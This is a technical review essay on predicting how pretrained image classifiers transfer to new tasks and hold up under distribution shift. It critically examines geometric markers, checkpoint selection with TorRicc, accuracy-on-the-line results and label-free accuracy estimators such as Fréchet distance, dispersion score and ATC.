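TorchVision released both versions of the three vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, at the same time, so here the labels "v1" and "v2" don't mean older and newer. Both versions started from networks trained to predict the hashtags on a large collection of photographs. For the version that Chou and colleagues call v1, the developers froze the network and only fitted a classifier to ImageNet. For v2, they then trained the whole network on ImageNet. The release notes recommend the frozen version as "great for transfer learning", so a developer who followed the documentation would have chosen v1, the same version that the rule selected.

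For the two largest ViTs, the rule was right on only one of nine datasets with ViT-H/14 and four of nine with ViT-L/16. Its errors with ViT-H/14 included wild species, where v2 led by ten points, and aircraft, where v2 led by eight.

These failures count against the idea that networks with more compressed classes transfer worse. Training all of ViT-L/16 on ImageNet lowered its *D* from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the table, but its accuracy on aircraft rose from 45.5% to 55.8%. Across the 13 architectures where the rule chose v1, the size of the drop in *D* was almost uncorrelated with v1's average lead (about −0.04).

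The failures may occur because ImageNet isn't really ID data for the frozen ViTs, which learned their representations from hashtagged photographs. A high *D* on ImageNet classes might then mean only that the network has never learned to group images by those classes, much like the high *D* of an untrained network. Further training could lower *D* and still improve the features. If so, the rule shouldn't be used to compare two networks whose main training data differ. But Chou and colleagues didn't set this limit in advance, so the failures count against the rule as they stated it.

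### Comparing different architectures

The rule compares two versions of the same architecture. Its markers can do badly at the apparently similar task of choosing between architectures, as four sizes of RegNet Y show. All the figures are for v1 weights, and the averages are calculated from the published probe results:

| RegNet Y | ImageNet accuracy | *D* | Average accuracy on the nine datasets |
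|---|---|---|---|
| 400MF | 74.1% | 10.98 | 60.5% |
| 800MF | 76.4% | 11.27 | 64.1% |
| 1.6GF | 78.0% | 11.06 | 65.0% |
| 16GF | 80.4% | 9.87 | 66.2% |

ImageNet accuracy ranks the four models in the correct order, while *D* ranks the best one last. This fits an earlier finding in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) of a 0.96 correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on new tasks after fine-tuning. The poor performance of ID accuracy in the v1–v2 test is thus specific to a case where one training recipe raised ImageNet accuracy but hurt transfer. A developer choosing among architectures should still look at ImageNet accuracy first.

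Simple rules can also be hard to beat when choosing among pretrained networks. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined scores that predict how well a pretrained network will do on a new task. These scores have an advantage over the markers because they use labelled images from that task. On a popular benchmark of 11 networks, the best score had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the true order, measured by a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the best networks. A fixed list with the bigger ResNets and DenseNets at the top reached 0.91, although it used no information from the new task. When Singh and colleagues removed the oversized networks, the correlations for most of the scores dropped sharply.

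### What remains after fine-tuning

Developers with enough data often use full fine-tuning instead of a linear probe, which means they continue training all of the network's weights on the new task. Chou and colleagues tried this with about 6,100 images of flowers and 8,100 of cars. Networks starting from v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions reached a similar final accuracy.

Kornblith and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared training objectives. After fine-tuning, the 5.5-point drop that label smoothing caused on cars shrank to 0.1 points, and the average over eight datasets was 86.3% with label smoothing and 86.2% without. They also found that the objectives mainly affected the last few layers, which helps explain why further training can undo the damage.

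Newer recipes may even do better after fine-tuning. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) compared several recipes for ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the resulting networks on seven datasets. Their most thorough recipe did best overall, although fine-tuning reduced the differences on some datasets, including cars. So the choice between v1 and v2 matters most to someone who needs to keep the network frozen, has little data, or can train only briefly.

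### A survey of 52 networks

No one seems to have independently replicated the v1–v2 test yet. The closest large survey, Yadav's *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), covers 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. Networks with a higher "effective dimension" in their final representations tended to have better ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights.

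Yadav predicts ordinary accuracy rather than failure under a shift, and uses a different measure from Chou and colleagues, so this result does not directly support theirs. A second analysis is labelled as transfer to CIFAR-10 and calculates the dimension from CIFAR-10 images, but the accuracy it predicts still appears to be that of the original ImageNet classifiers.

Yadav's effective dimension is the participation ratio of all the images pooled together, whereas Chou and colleagues measure the object manifolds of the training classes. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a network shrinks each of its 1,000 classes to a point and spaces the points evenly, no variation remains within any class, but the points spread equally over 999 directions, so the pooled participation ratio is 999. A high value in Yadav's survey may therefore reflect well-separated classes, which would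 naturally go with high accuracy.

This would also explain why the relationship reversed in eight language models that Yadav fine-tuned to tell positive from negative reviews. Models with a lower dimension were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between dimension and accuracy. If two classes each shrink to a point, they differ in only one direction, so the ideal dimension is 1. The most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27. On a task with three classes, where the ideal is 2, the best of four models had 1.89.

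Yadav's noise experiments are more directly relevant to *D*. Adding random noise to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. A developer who measures a high dimension in a downloaded network still needs other evidence that the extra variation is useful, such as a quick probe on a few hundred labelled images.

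## Corrupted images and checkpoints from one training run

Accuracy on the ordinary test set already gives developers an easily obtained forecast of how a network will perform on foggy or noisy images of familiar classes. A marker is worth calculating for such shifts only if it improves on that forecast.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed how hard this can be. They trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large convolutional networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for:

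| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| New test images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 images with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
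| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.40 |

The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 95% becomes 1.64, and 90% becomes 1.28. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% ID accuracy gets about 87.5% on the shifted data, and a model with 90% gets about 81.5%. Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a case with two classes, each a round cloud of points. If the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, every linear classifier trained without knowledge of the shift falls close to a line with slope α/γ.

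### Where the line breaks down

The same theory helps explain the poor result for Gaussian noise. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction. The noise therefore harms classifiers that rely on the low-variance directions most, and two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can differ in how much they rely on them. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

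The tumour images are a more worrying exception because the shift is real. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't help (R² was 0.39), but stopping each run at its best ID validation accuracy raised R² to 0.77. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining between hospitals, had the same effect.

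Stopping early also matters in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), which examines networks trained on coloured digits. The colour partly predicts the digit in training but is less predictive in the shifted data. When the training set had few wrong labels, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. With many wrong labels the relationship reversed, unless training stopped before the networks had fitted those labels. So how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy can depend on how long the networks have trained. A misleading cue can also make the relationship nonlinear without reversing it everywhere. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives a moon shape instead of a line.

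The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy may come from the choice of test data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for groups of images on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. A search this flexible would probably find some groups by chance, but the images within their groups are also semantically related, which chance wouldn't produce.

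*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a misleading cue, and shows that the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets it audits still show this relationship, so they are poor tests of this kind of failure. That could also explain why ordinary training did as well as purpose-built methods on all seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, since ignoring a cue doesn't improve accuracy if the cue still works in the shifted data.

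The line also doesn't help much in choosing between networks with nearly equal ID accuracy, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50. A marker that could rank those copies by accuracy on corrupted images would be valuable even if it were a worse predictor than ID accuracy everywhere else.

### Corrupted images in the CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues tested the networks from their CIFAR-10 sweep on corrupted versions of the original images. They present results for the five main architectures trained with SGD, on six of the 19 corruptions in the standard CIFAR-10-C collection: Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. ID test accuracy was the best predictor overall, but it did not always work, which is unsurprising given that Gaussian noise is one of the six. The geometric patterns differed across corruptions, and Chou and colleagues conclude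 that their link between compressed object manifolds and poor OOD performance applies to new classes but not to corruptions.

This negative result is useful because ID accuracy beat the geometric markers even though it varied by only about seven points in the sweep. That narrow range made it much harder for ID accuracy to predict well than in Miller and colleagues' collection, which includes very weak classifiers.

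It also means that the best network for one shift may be a bad choice for another. For example, among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, the correlation between test accuracy and effective dimension is −0.81 or lower. If test accuracy in that group also correlates above about 0.59 with accuracy on some corruption, effective dimension must correlate negatively with accuracy on that corruption. A developer who picked a VGG-19 for its high effective dimension, hoping for good transfer, would tend to get a network with low accuracy on that corruption.

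### How TorRicc works

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion about geometry and corrupted images. Their method, TorRicc, is meant for choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save at intervals during training. It needs labelled ID images but nothing from deployment:

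1. Record the network's representations of a sample of ID images from each class, and scale each representation to length 1.
2. Build a graph for each class by connecting two images if each is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. Closer pairs get a larger weight, exp(−distance² / (σᵢσⱼ)), where σᵢ is the distance from image *i* to its *k*-th neighbour.
3. Calculate a "torsion" for each graph, which describes its overall connectivity.
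4. Calculate the average curvature of the graph's edges, which describes how much neighbouring images share their neighbours.
5. Average both measures over the classes.

Torsion comes from the graph's normalised Laplacian. This matrix has 1s on its diagonal and −*w*ᵢⱼ/√(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ) everywhere else, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between images *i* and *j* (zero if there is none) and *d*ᵢ is the total weight of the edges at image *i*. Its eigenvalues λ contain a lot of information about how the graph hangs together. One of them is always zero, and each further separate piece of the graph adds another zero. The torsion is the logarithm of the product of the rest:

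torsion = sum of log λ over all non-zero eigenvalues

Three images in a row, with equal weights on the two edges, give eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 2, so the torsion is log 2, or 0.69. Connecting the two end images makes a triangle with eigenvalues of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which raises the torsion to log 2.25, or 0.81. Hazratian and Zia interpret high torsion as a sign of a tangled class with many loops, and expect robust networks to have low torsion.

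The curvature is Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which borrows an idea from the geometry of curved surfaces. Spread one unit of sand over the neighbours of image *u*, in proportion to the edge weights, and do the same for a neighbouring image *v*. Let *W* be the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel to turn the first arrangement into the second. The curvature of the edge is

κ(*u*, *v*) = 1 − *W* / (distance between *u* and *v*)

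In the triangle, half of the sand already sits on the shared neighbour and the other half moves one step, so *W* is ½ and the curvature is ½. In the row of three, all the sand moves one step, so the curvature is 0. Where a graph branches like a tree, most of the sand has to move more than one step and the curvature is negative. Hazratian and Zia expect robust networks to have high curvature, because a small disturbance to an image should then leave it with mostly the same neighbours.

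Turning the row into a triangle therefore counts as bad by one measure and good by the other. The two measures don't necessarily conflict in large graphs, but this example makes it harder to accept that torsion reflects harmful tangling, because the extra edge also gives the images shared neighbours.

To combine the measures, TorRicc converts each one to standard deviations from its average over the run's checkpoints and subtracts curvature from torsion. The result is called the GeoScore, and a low score is supposed to be good. Because the averages come from one run, the score can't be used to compare networks from different runs.

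### Correlations within one run

Hazratian and Zia trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints along the way, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and OOD accuracy:

| Measure | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly representations spread over directions) | +0.93 |
| Feature norm (typical length of a representation) | −0.91 |
| Torsion | −0.88 |
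| Heat trace (another summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues) | +0.84 |
| H₀ lifetime (how scattered a class's images are) | −0.70 |
| Ollivier-Ricci curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA (a measure of similarity between representations) | +0.11 |

These correlations are high, but they come from checkpoints of one run, which share a time trend. If OOD accuracy rises at every checkpoint, it has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the checkpoint number and with the total electricity the run has used. Any property of the network that changes steadily during training will correlate with OOD accuracy nearly as strongly, whether or not it has anything to do with robustness.

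The table gives good reason to suspect this. Feature norm and anisotropy both have stronger correlations than torsion, and neither requires a graph. Hazratian and Zia write that their measures capture structure that norm-based measures miss, but their figures don't support that. The very small *p*-values they report (1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for torsion) don't support it either, because the usual calculation treats checkpoints as independent, while each one is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The *p*-values also imply different numbers of checkpoints for different measures, about 20 for curvature and more than 40 for torsion, so the ranking in the table may not be a fair comparison.

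The comparison also leaves out ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues evaluated ResNets after each of 350 training epochs and plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. The points lay on the same line as those for their fully trained models on CIFAR-10.2, on images corrupted with fog and on another set of images with the same ten classes, with R² above 0.99 each time. ID accuracy would therefore probably have predicted OOD accuracy better than torsion did on at least some of TorRicc's shifts, and developers usually record it anyway.

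Hazratian and Zia ran several controls. The correlations for torsion and curvature collapsed or changed sign when they shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, or rewired the graphs while keeping each image's number of edges. Rotating the representations or projecting them onto random directions, which roughly preserves distances, left the correlations mostly intact. This is decent evidence that the measures depend on which images lie near each other, but it doesn't rule out the time trend as the source of the correlations. Training gradually groups images by class, so even if that grouping did nothing for robustness, a measure of the real neighbourhoods would track the progress of training and a measure of scrambled ones wouldn't.

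The correlations also grew with corruption severity, which Hazratian and Zia take as a sign that geometry matters most under difficult shifts. To support this, they would need to show that the correlation for ID accuracy, or for the checkpoint number, doesn't grow in the same way.

A better test would compare checkpoints from many runs at the same point in training. Researchers could also check whether a change in torsion between two neighbouring checkpoints predicts a change in OOD accuracy, which would remove most of the shared trend.

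### Choosing a checkpoint

The practical claim is that TorRicc can be used to pick a good checkpoint without OOD labels. Results for two shifts are below. Tiny-ImageNet-C consists of corrupted images from a dataset other than CIFAR-10, but the measures still come from CIFAR-10 images.

| Chosen by | CIFAR shift | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | Epoch 199: 89.75% | Epoch 40: 33.01% |
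| Lowest torsion | Epoch 199: 89.75% | Epoch 20: 32.49% |
| Highest curvature | Epoch 60: 71.25% | Epoch 60: 32.46% |
| Lowest GeoScore | Epoch 160: 86.25% | Epoch 60: 32.46% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

On the CIFAR shift, the last checkpoint listed is also the best. Selecting by torsion gives this checkpoint, but so does simply keeping the final network. The checkpoint selected by the GeoScore is 3.5 points worse, and the one selected by curvature is 18.5 points worse. Hazratian and Zia recommend the GeoScore as the more stable choice, but here it did worse than torsion alone.

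Tiny-ImageNet-C is a more interesting test because the best checkpoint comes early, so keeping the final network would miss it. Correlations with accuracy were again strong: −0.77 for torsion, +0.85 for curvature and −0.83 for the GeoScore. Choosing a checkpoint by any of the three measures gave an accuracy within 0.6 points of the best. But the published comparison omits the accuracy of the last checkpoint and of a typical one. If most checkpoints score between 32% and 33%, almost any choice would be near the best. It is also unclear how Hazratian and Zia score a network with ten outputs on a dataset with 200 classes.

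The two columns are also inconsistent with each other. Hazratian and Zia say that they used the same checkpoints for both shifts and calculated every measure from CIFAR-10 images alone, so the checkpoint with the lowest torsion should be the same in both columns. Instead it changes from epoch 199 to epoch 20, and the checkpoint selected by GeoScore changes from epoch 160 to epoch 60. Either the sets of checkpoints or the calculations must have differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the Tiny-ImageNet-C result is weak evidence that one marker works for both shifts.

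The best checkpoint can also depend on the performance measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct answers, across a model's stored checkpoints. On ID data, perplexity fell as the model's task score rose (a correlation of −0.94). On OOD data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident, including when it was wrong. A developer who also needs trustworthy probabilities may therefore want a checkpoint other than the one with the highest OOD accuracy.

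### Disconnected graphs

Hazratian and Zia justify torsion with Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem. A spanning tree is a set of edges that links all the points of a graph without forming a loop. They write that the product of the non-zero eigenvalues is proportional to the number of spanning trees. This isn't quite right for the normalised Laplacian, whose product also depends on the total weight at each point. The triangle has three spanning trees and the row of three has one, but their products are 2.25 and 2.

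A more serious problem is that the graphs were almost certainly disconnected, and a disconnected graph has no spanning trees. Their check of different values of *k* lists the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the algebraic connectivity, which is zero exactly when a graph is in separate pieces. The listed values are all around 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a computer's rounding error. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues still produces a number, but it combines the separate pieces and may change simply because a class breaks into more or fewer of them. Counting the pieces at each checkpoint would show whether that count predicts accuracy just as well.

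The published torsions are also too large for the stated formula. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian for *n* connected points add up to *n*, so the product of the *n* − 1 non-zero ones can't exceed (*n*/(*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. That bound is always less than *e*, so the torsion of a connected graph is below 1. Hazratian and Zia report torsions of about 499 for *k* = 10 and 1,002 for *k* = 15. Each separate piece of a graph adds less than 1, so the second figure would require more than a thousand pieces in the graph of a single class, which is hard to believe when each image can have up to 15 neighbours. Perhaps their code uses an unnormalised Laplacian, which would make torsion also depend on the number and weight of the edges. The correlation of −0.88 could still be real, but it would involve a different quantity from the one they define.

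### Finished networks and stages of training

Chou and colleagues found ID accuracy to be the best predictor of performance on corrupted images, and Hazratian and Zia found strong correlations for geometry. These results don't directly conflict, since neither study tested the other's preferred predictor. Chou and colleagues also compared networks that had finished training and differed in their settings and seeds, while Hazratian and Zia compared checkpoints with the same settings that differed in how much the network had learned.

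Early in training, a network has loosely grouped classes and low accuracy on every kind of image, and both improve as training continues. Once training is complete, the remaining differences in geometry between networks come from the training settings, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the same pattern. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary well among children of different ages, because both increase as children grow up, but it predicts almost nothing about vocabulary among adults.

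This may also explain why tightly grouped classes went with better results in one study and worse results in the other. Within the TorRicc run, checkpoints whose classes were less scattered did better on shifted images, while in the sweep, finished networks with more varied representations did better on new classes. A network has to group images by class to recognise those classes, with or without fog, and this grouping hurts other tasks only if it goes too far.

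The closest thing to a test of neighbourhood measures on separately trained networks uses radar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compares 50 trained instances of a model by the share of test images whose representations have close neighbours in the training data. This measure requires the test images, though not their labels, so it isn't a marker in the strict sense. On one dataset, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on the number of neighbours. On the others, the correlation was not statistically significant, and on one of them the estimates were negative. These correlations are far below those within the TorRicc run, although the measure and the kind of image also differ.

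A direct comparison would take fairly little work, because the five main SGD groups in the sweep contain 240 finished networks and Chou and colleagues have released their code. Someone could calculate torsion, curvature, feature norm and ID accuracy for all 240 and see which best predicts accuracy on each of the 19 corruptions, first across all the settings and then among networks that differ only in their seed.

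## Estimates that use unlabelled data from deployment

A hospital that installs a network to read X-rays will soon have thousands of its own images to run through it, even if nobody has checked the diagnoses. The hospital can use these images to measure how its inputs differ from the training data and how the network responds to them. An estimate based on these measurements can differ from one hospital to the next, whereas a marker cannot.

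Some studies test whether these estimates can predict which of many datasets a network will do badly on, while others test whether they can predict which of many networks will do best on a given dataset. A method can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### The Fréchet distance

An early approach measured how far the representations move between training and deployment. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, recorded penultimate-layer representations for both sets of images, and calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set. The Fréchet distance (FD) between the sets is

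FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far the centre has moved, and the second how much the spread has changed. If the layer has only one unit, the formula reduces to

FD = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a network answers "dog" when this unit's activation is positive and "cat" when it is negative. In the training data every cat has an activation of −2 and every dog +2, in equal numbers, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. Here are three possible deployment sets:

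| Set | Cats | Dogs | Mean | Standard deviation | FD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 100% |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.25 | 50% |
| C | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 0% |

The distance is the same each time because it depends only on how much the distribution of representations has changed, not on whether the change moved any images across the decision boundary.

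In practice, large changes usually do go with low accuracy. Deng and Zheng trained a classifier on 12 kinds of object and made 1,600 artificial test sets by replacing the backgrounds of labelled images and applying random transformations, such as rotation or changed brightness. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. They then fitted a straight line to the artificial sets and used it to estimate accuracy on real collections of photographs:

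| Photographs | True accuracy | Estimate from distance | Estimate from distance, mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, so the objects are easy to recognise but the images are very different from the training data. The distance is therefore large and the estimate is much too low. A small neural network that also received the mean and covariance did better, perhaps because it could learn which changes are harmless. However, it was trained only on artificial shifts, and Deng and Zheng acknowledge that it would still return an accuracy estimate if every image belonged to a class the classifier had never seen.

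### The dispersion score

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found real cases like sets A and B. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, two sets of corrupted images had Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0, but the network's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other. Their alternative, the dispersion score, needs no training data. It measures how far apart the predicted classes lie:

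1. Group the deployment images by the class that the network predicts.
2. Calculate the mean representation μⱼ of each group and the mean μ of all the images.
3. With *m*ⱼ images in group *j* and *k* classes in total, calculate

S = log( Σⱼ *m*ⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (*k* − 1) )

In the cat and dog example, set A gets a high score because its two groups are far apart. In set B, the network calls every image a dog, so the only group's mean is the overall mean and the sum is zero. The score therefore distinguishes A from B, which the Fréchet distance couldn't do. But set C, where every answer is wrong, gets the same score as A.

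The dispersion score predicted error on corrupted images very well. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, a linear fit to the score explained 97% of the variation in error across the corruptions, compared with 85% for the Fréchet distance. The dispersion score also worked well with as few as 50 deployment images. How tightly the images clustered around the mean of their predicted class was almost unrelated to error.

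Set C has a real counterpart in adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network give wrong answers. When Xie and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images, the predicted classes moved further apart even as accuracy fell. The attack pushed images into the wrong groups and then increased the distance between the groups. A line fitted on ordinary corruptions to predict accuracy from the dispersion score had a mean squared error of 1.36 on these images. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, some predictions must have fallen outside that range. The rival methods, with errors from 0.85 to 0.93, weren't usable either. Grouping the images by their true classes lowered the dispersion score's error to 0.48, which supports the explanation that wrong grouping caused much of the problem.

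### Confidence and agreement

Other methods use only a network's outputs. Deng and Zheng estimated accuracy by counting the answers given with a confidence above a fixed threshold, but a threshold that worked for photographs gave an estimate that was off by 18 points for digits. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets the threshold from labelled ID data. If the network gets 10% of the ID images wrong, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of all the ID images fall below it, say at 0.7. If 25% of the deployment images then fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%.

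Agreement methods compare the answers of separately trained networks. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of images, their average error is at least 15%. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because two networks that have learned the same misleading cue will make the same mistakes.

Recent work has mostly refined these ideas. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models before applying a threshold like ATC's. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 197 shifts, including skin-lesion images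 from seven outside collections, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Averages like this can hide serious problems. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes of an unbalanced CIFAR-10, the adapted methods still had an average error of 21.7 points after adjusting each class separately. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a network detects, were off by 15 points on average. A clinic could therefore know its network's overall accuracy fairly well but have little idea how many cancers the network misses.

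*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence tend to overstate how well deployed detectors perform, which is more dangerous than understating it. In that study, the overstatement is closely related to how much the mix of predicted classes has changed.

### A comparison on 29 shifts

The broadest recent comparison comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, who applied ten methods to 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the networks' true accuracies. The Fréchet distance is not among the ten methods, but the other three are:

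| Shift | ATC | Agreement | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |
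| Datasets with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

The dispersion score did much worse here than in its original tests, probably in part because the task is different. Xie and colleagues compared datasets on one network at a time, whereas the benchmark compares networks with different architectures. Doubling every activation in a network adds log 4 to its dispersion score without changing its predictions. Differences in activation scale can therefore easily distort a ranking of many networks, although they can't affect a comparison within one network.

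On the chest X-rays, dispersion was the only one of the ten methods with a correlation above 0.7. This is weak evidence for adopting it in a hospital, because some high correlations could easily occur by chance across ten methods and 29 datasets. The 30 networks in that test also came from only six starting configurations, with five seeds each. On a dataset of online comments, dispersion had a correlation of −0.85.

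None of the ten methods passed 0.7 on the blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, and Yu and colleagues found that networks tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will be wrong about these images. Another method, which compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix in the ID data, had a correlation of −0.92. This is probably because everyone in this test set is blond, so a network that answers correctly produces a very unusual mix of predictions and is rated poorly, while a network that calls most of them "not blond" produces a more normal mix and is rated better.

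Methods developed for image classifiers may not work for other tasks either. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) adapted several of these methods, including the Fréchet distance, to choose between models that search collections of text, and found that the methods were not effective at identifying the best models.

### Why no method works for every shift

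Zhao's impossibility argument, described in the first section, concerned inputs that never occur in training. Unlabelled data show which inputs occur in deployment, but they don't determine how many of them the network answers correctly, even when all of those inputs also occur in training.

Suppose that a network diagnoses an illness whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Among 100 training patients, 50 are ill and 45 of them have a shadow, while 15 of the 50 healthy patients have one too. The network is right about 45 ill and 35 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 80%. At a new hospital, 84 of 100 X-rays show a shadow. At least three explanations fit:

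| What changed at the new hospital | Patients who are ill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are ill, but the illness looks the same as before | 90 | 88% |
| More patients have shadows, but a shadow means the same as before | 65 | 77% |
| A faulty scanner adds shadows to healthy patients' X-rays | 50 | 56% |

The network receives the same 84 shadows in all three cases, so its representations and confidence are also the same. The Fréchet distance, the dispersion score, ATC and any other method that uses no labels from deployment would therefore give the same estimate for all three, and that estimate would be wrong for at least two.

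Garg and colleagues prove in general that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if the unlabelled data, the training data and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the correct labels depend on the inputs in the new setting. The first explanation in the table is an example of label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same. The second is an example of covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but each input keeps the same chance of belonging to each class. Either assumption makes estimation possible, but a method that is correct under one gives the wrong answer under the other. Neither assumption holds if the scanner is faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift.

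The same limit applies to systems that return a set of possible answers with a guarantee that the set usually contains the right one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without new labels, maintaining this guarantee for every class while keeping the sets useful also requires an assumption about how labels depend on inputs.

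A small labelled sample avoids this problem. If a doctor labels 100 randomly chosen X-rays, the average error of the resulting accuracy estimate is at most about four points, whatever caused the shift. That is close to the 3.5-point error of the improved version of ATC on its test shifts. Label-free estimates therefore make most sense when even 100 labels are hard to get, or when someone wants a new estimate every day. A sudden change in the estimate can then be a reason to collect labels.

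### Warnings for single inputs

Two kinds of detector are meant to identify which X-rays need a second look, which an estimate for a whole hospital can't do. An OOD detector flags unusual inputs, and a misclassification detector flags wrong answers. An image from a class that the network doesn't know is both unusual and certain to be misclassified, since every available answer is wrong. Other unusual inputs can be easy to classify, as the Caltech photographs were. Networks can also be confidently wrong about inputs that are ordinary in most respects, as they were about the faces of blond men.

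*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding wrong answers on in-distribution images, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The best scores for finding images of unknown classes depended on the network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the logits did well when the new images resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive as the images became less similar. In vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct a representation.

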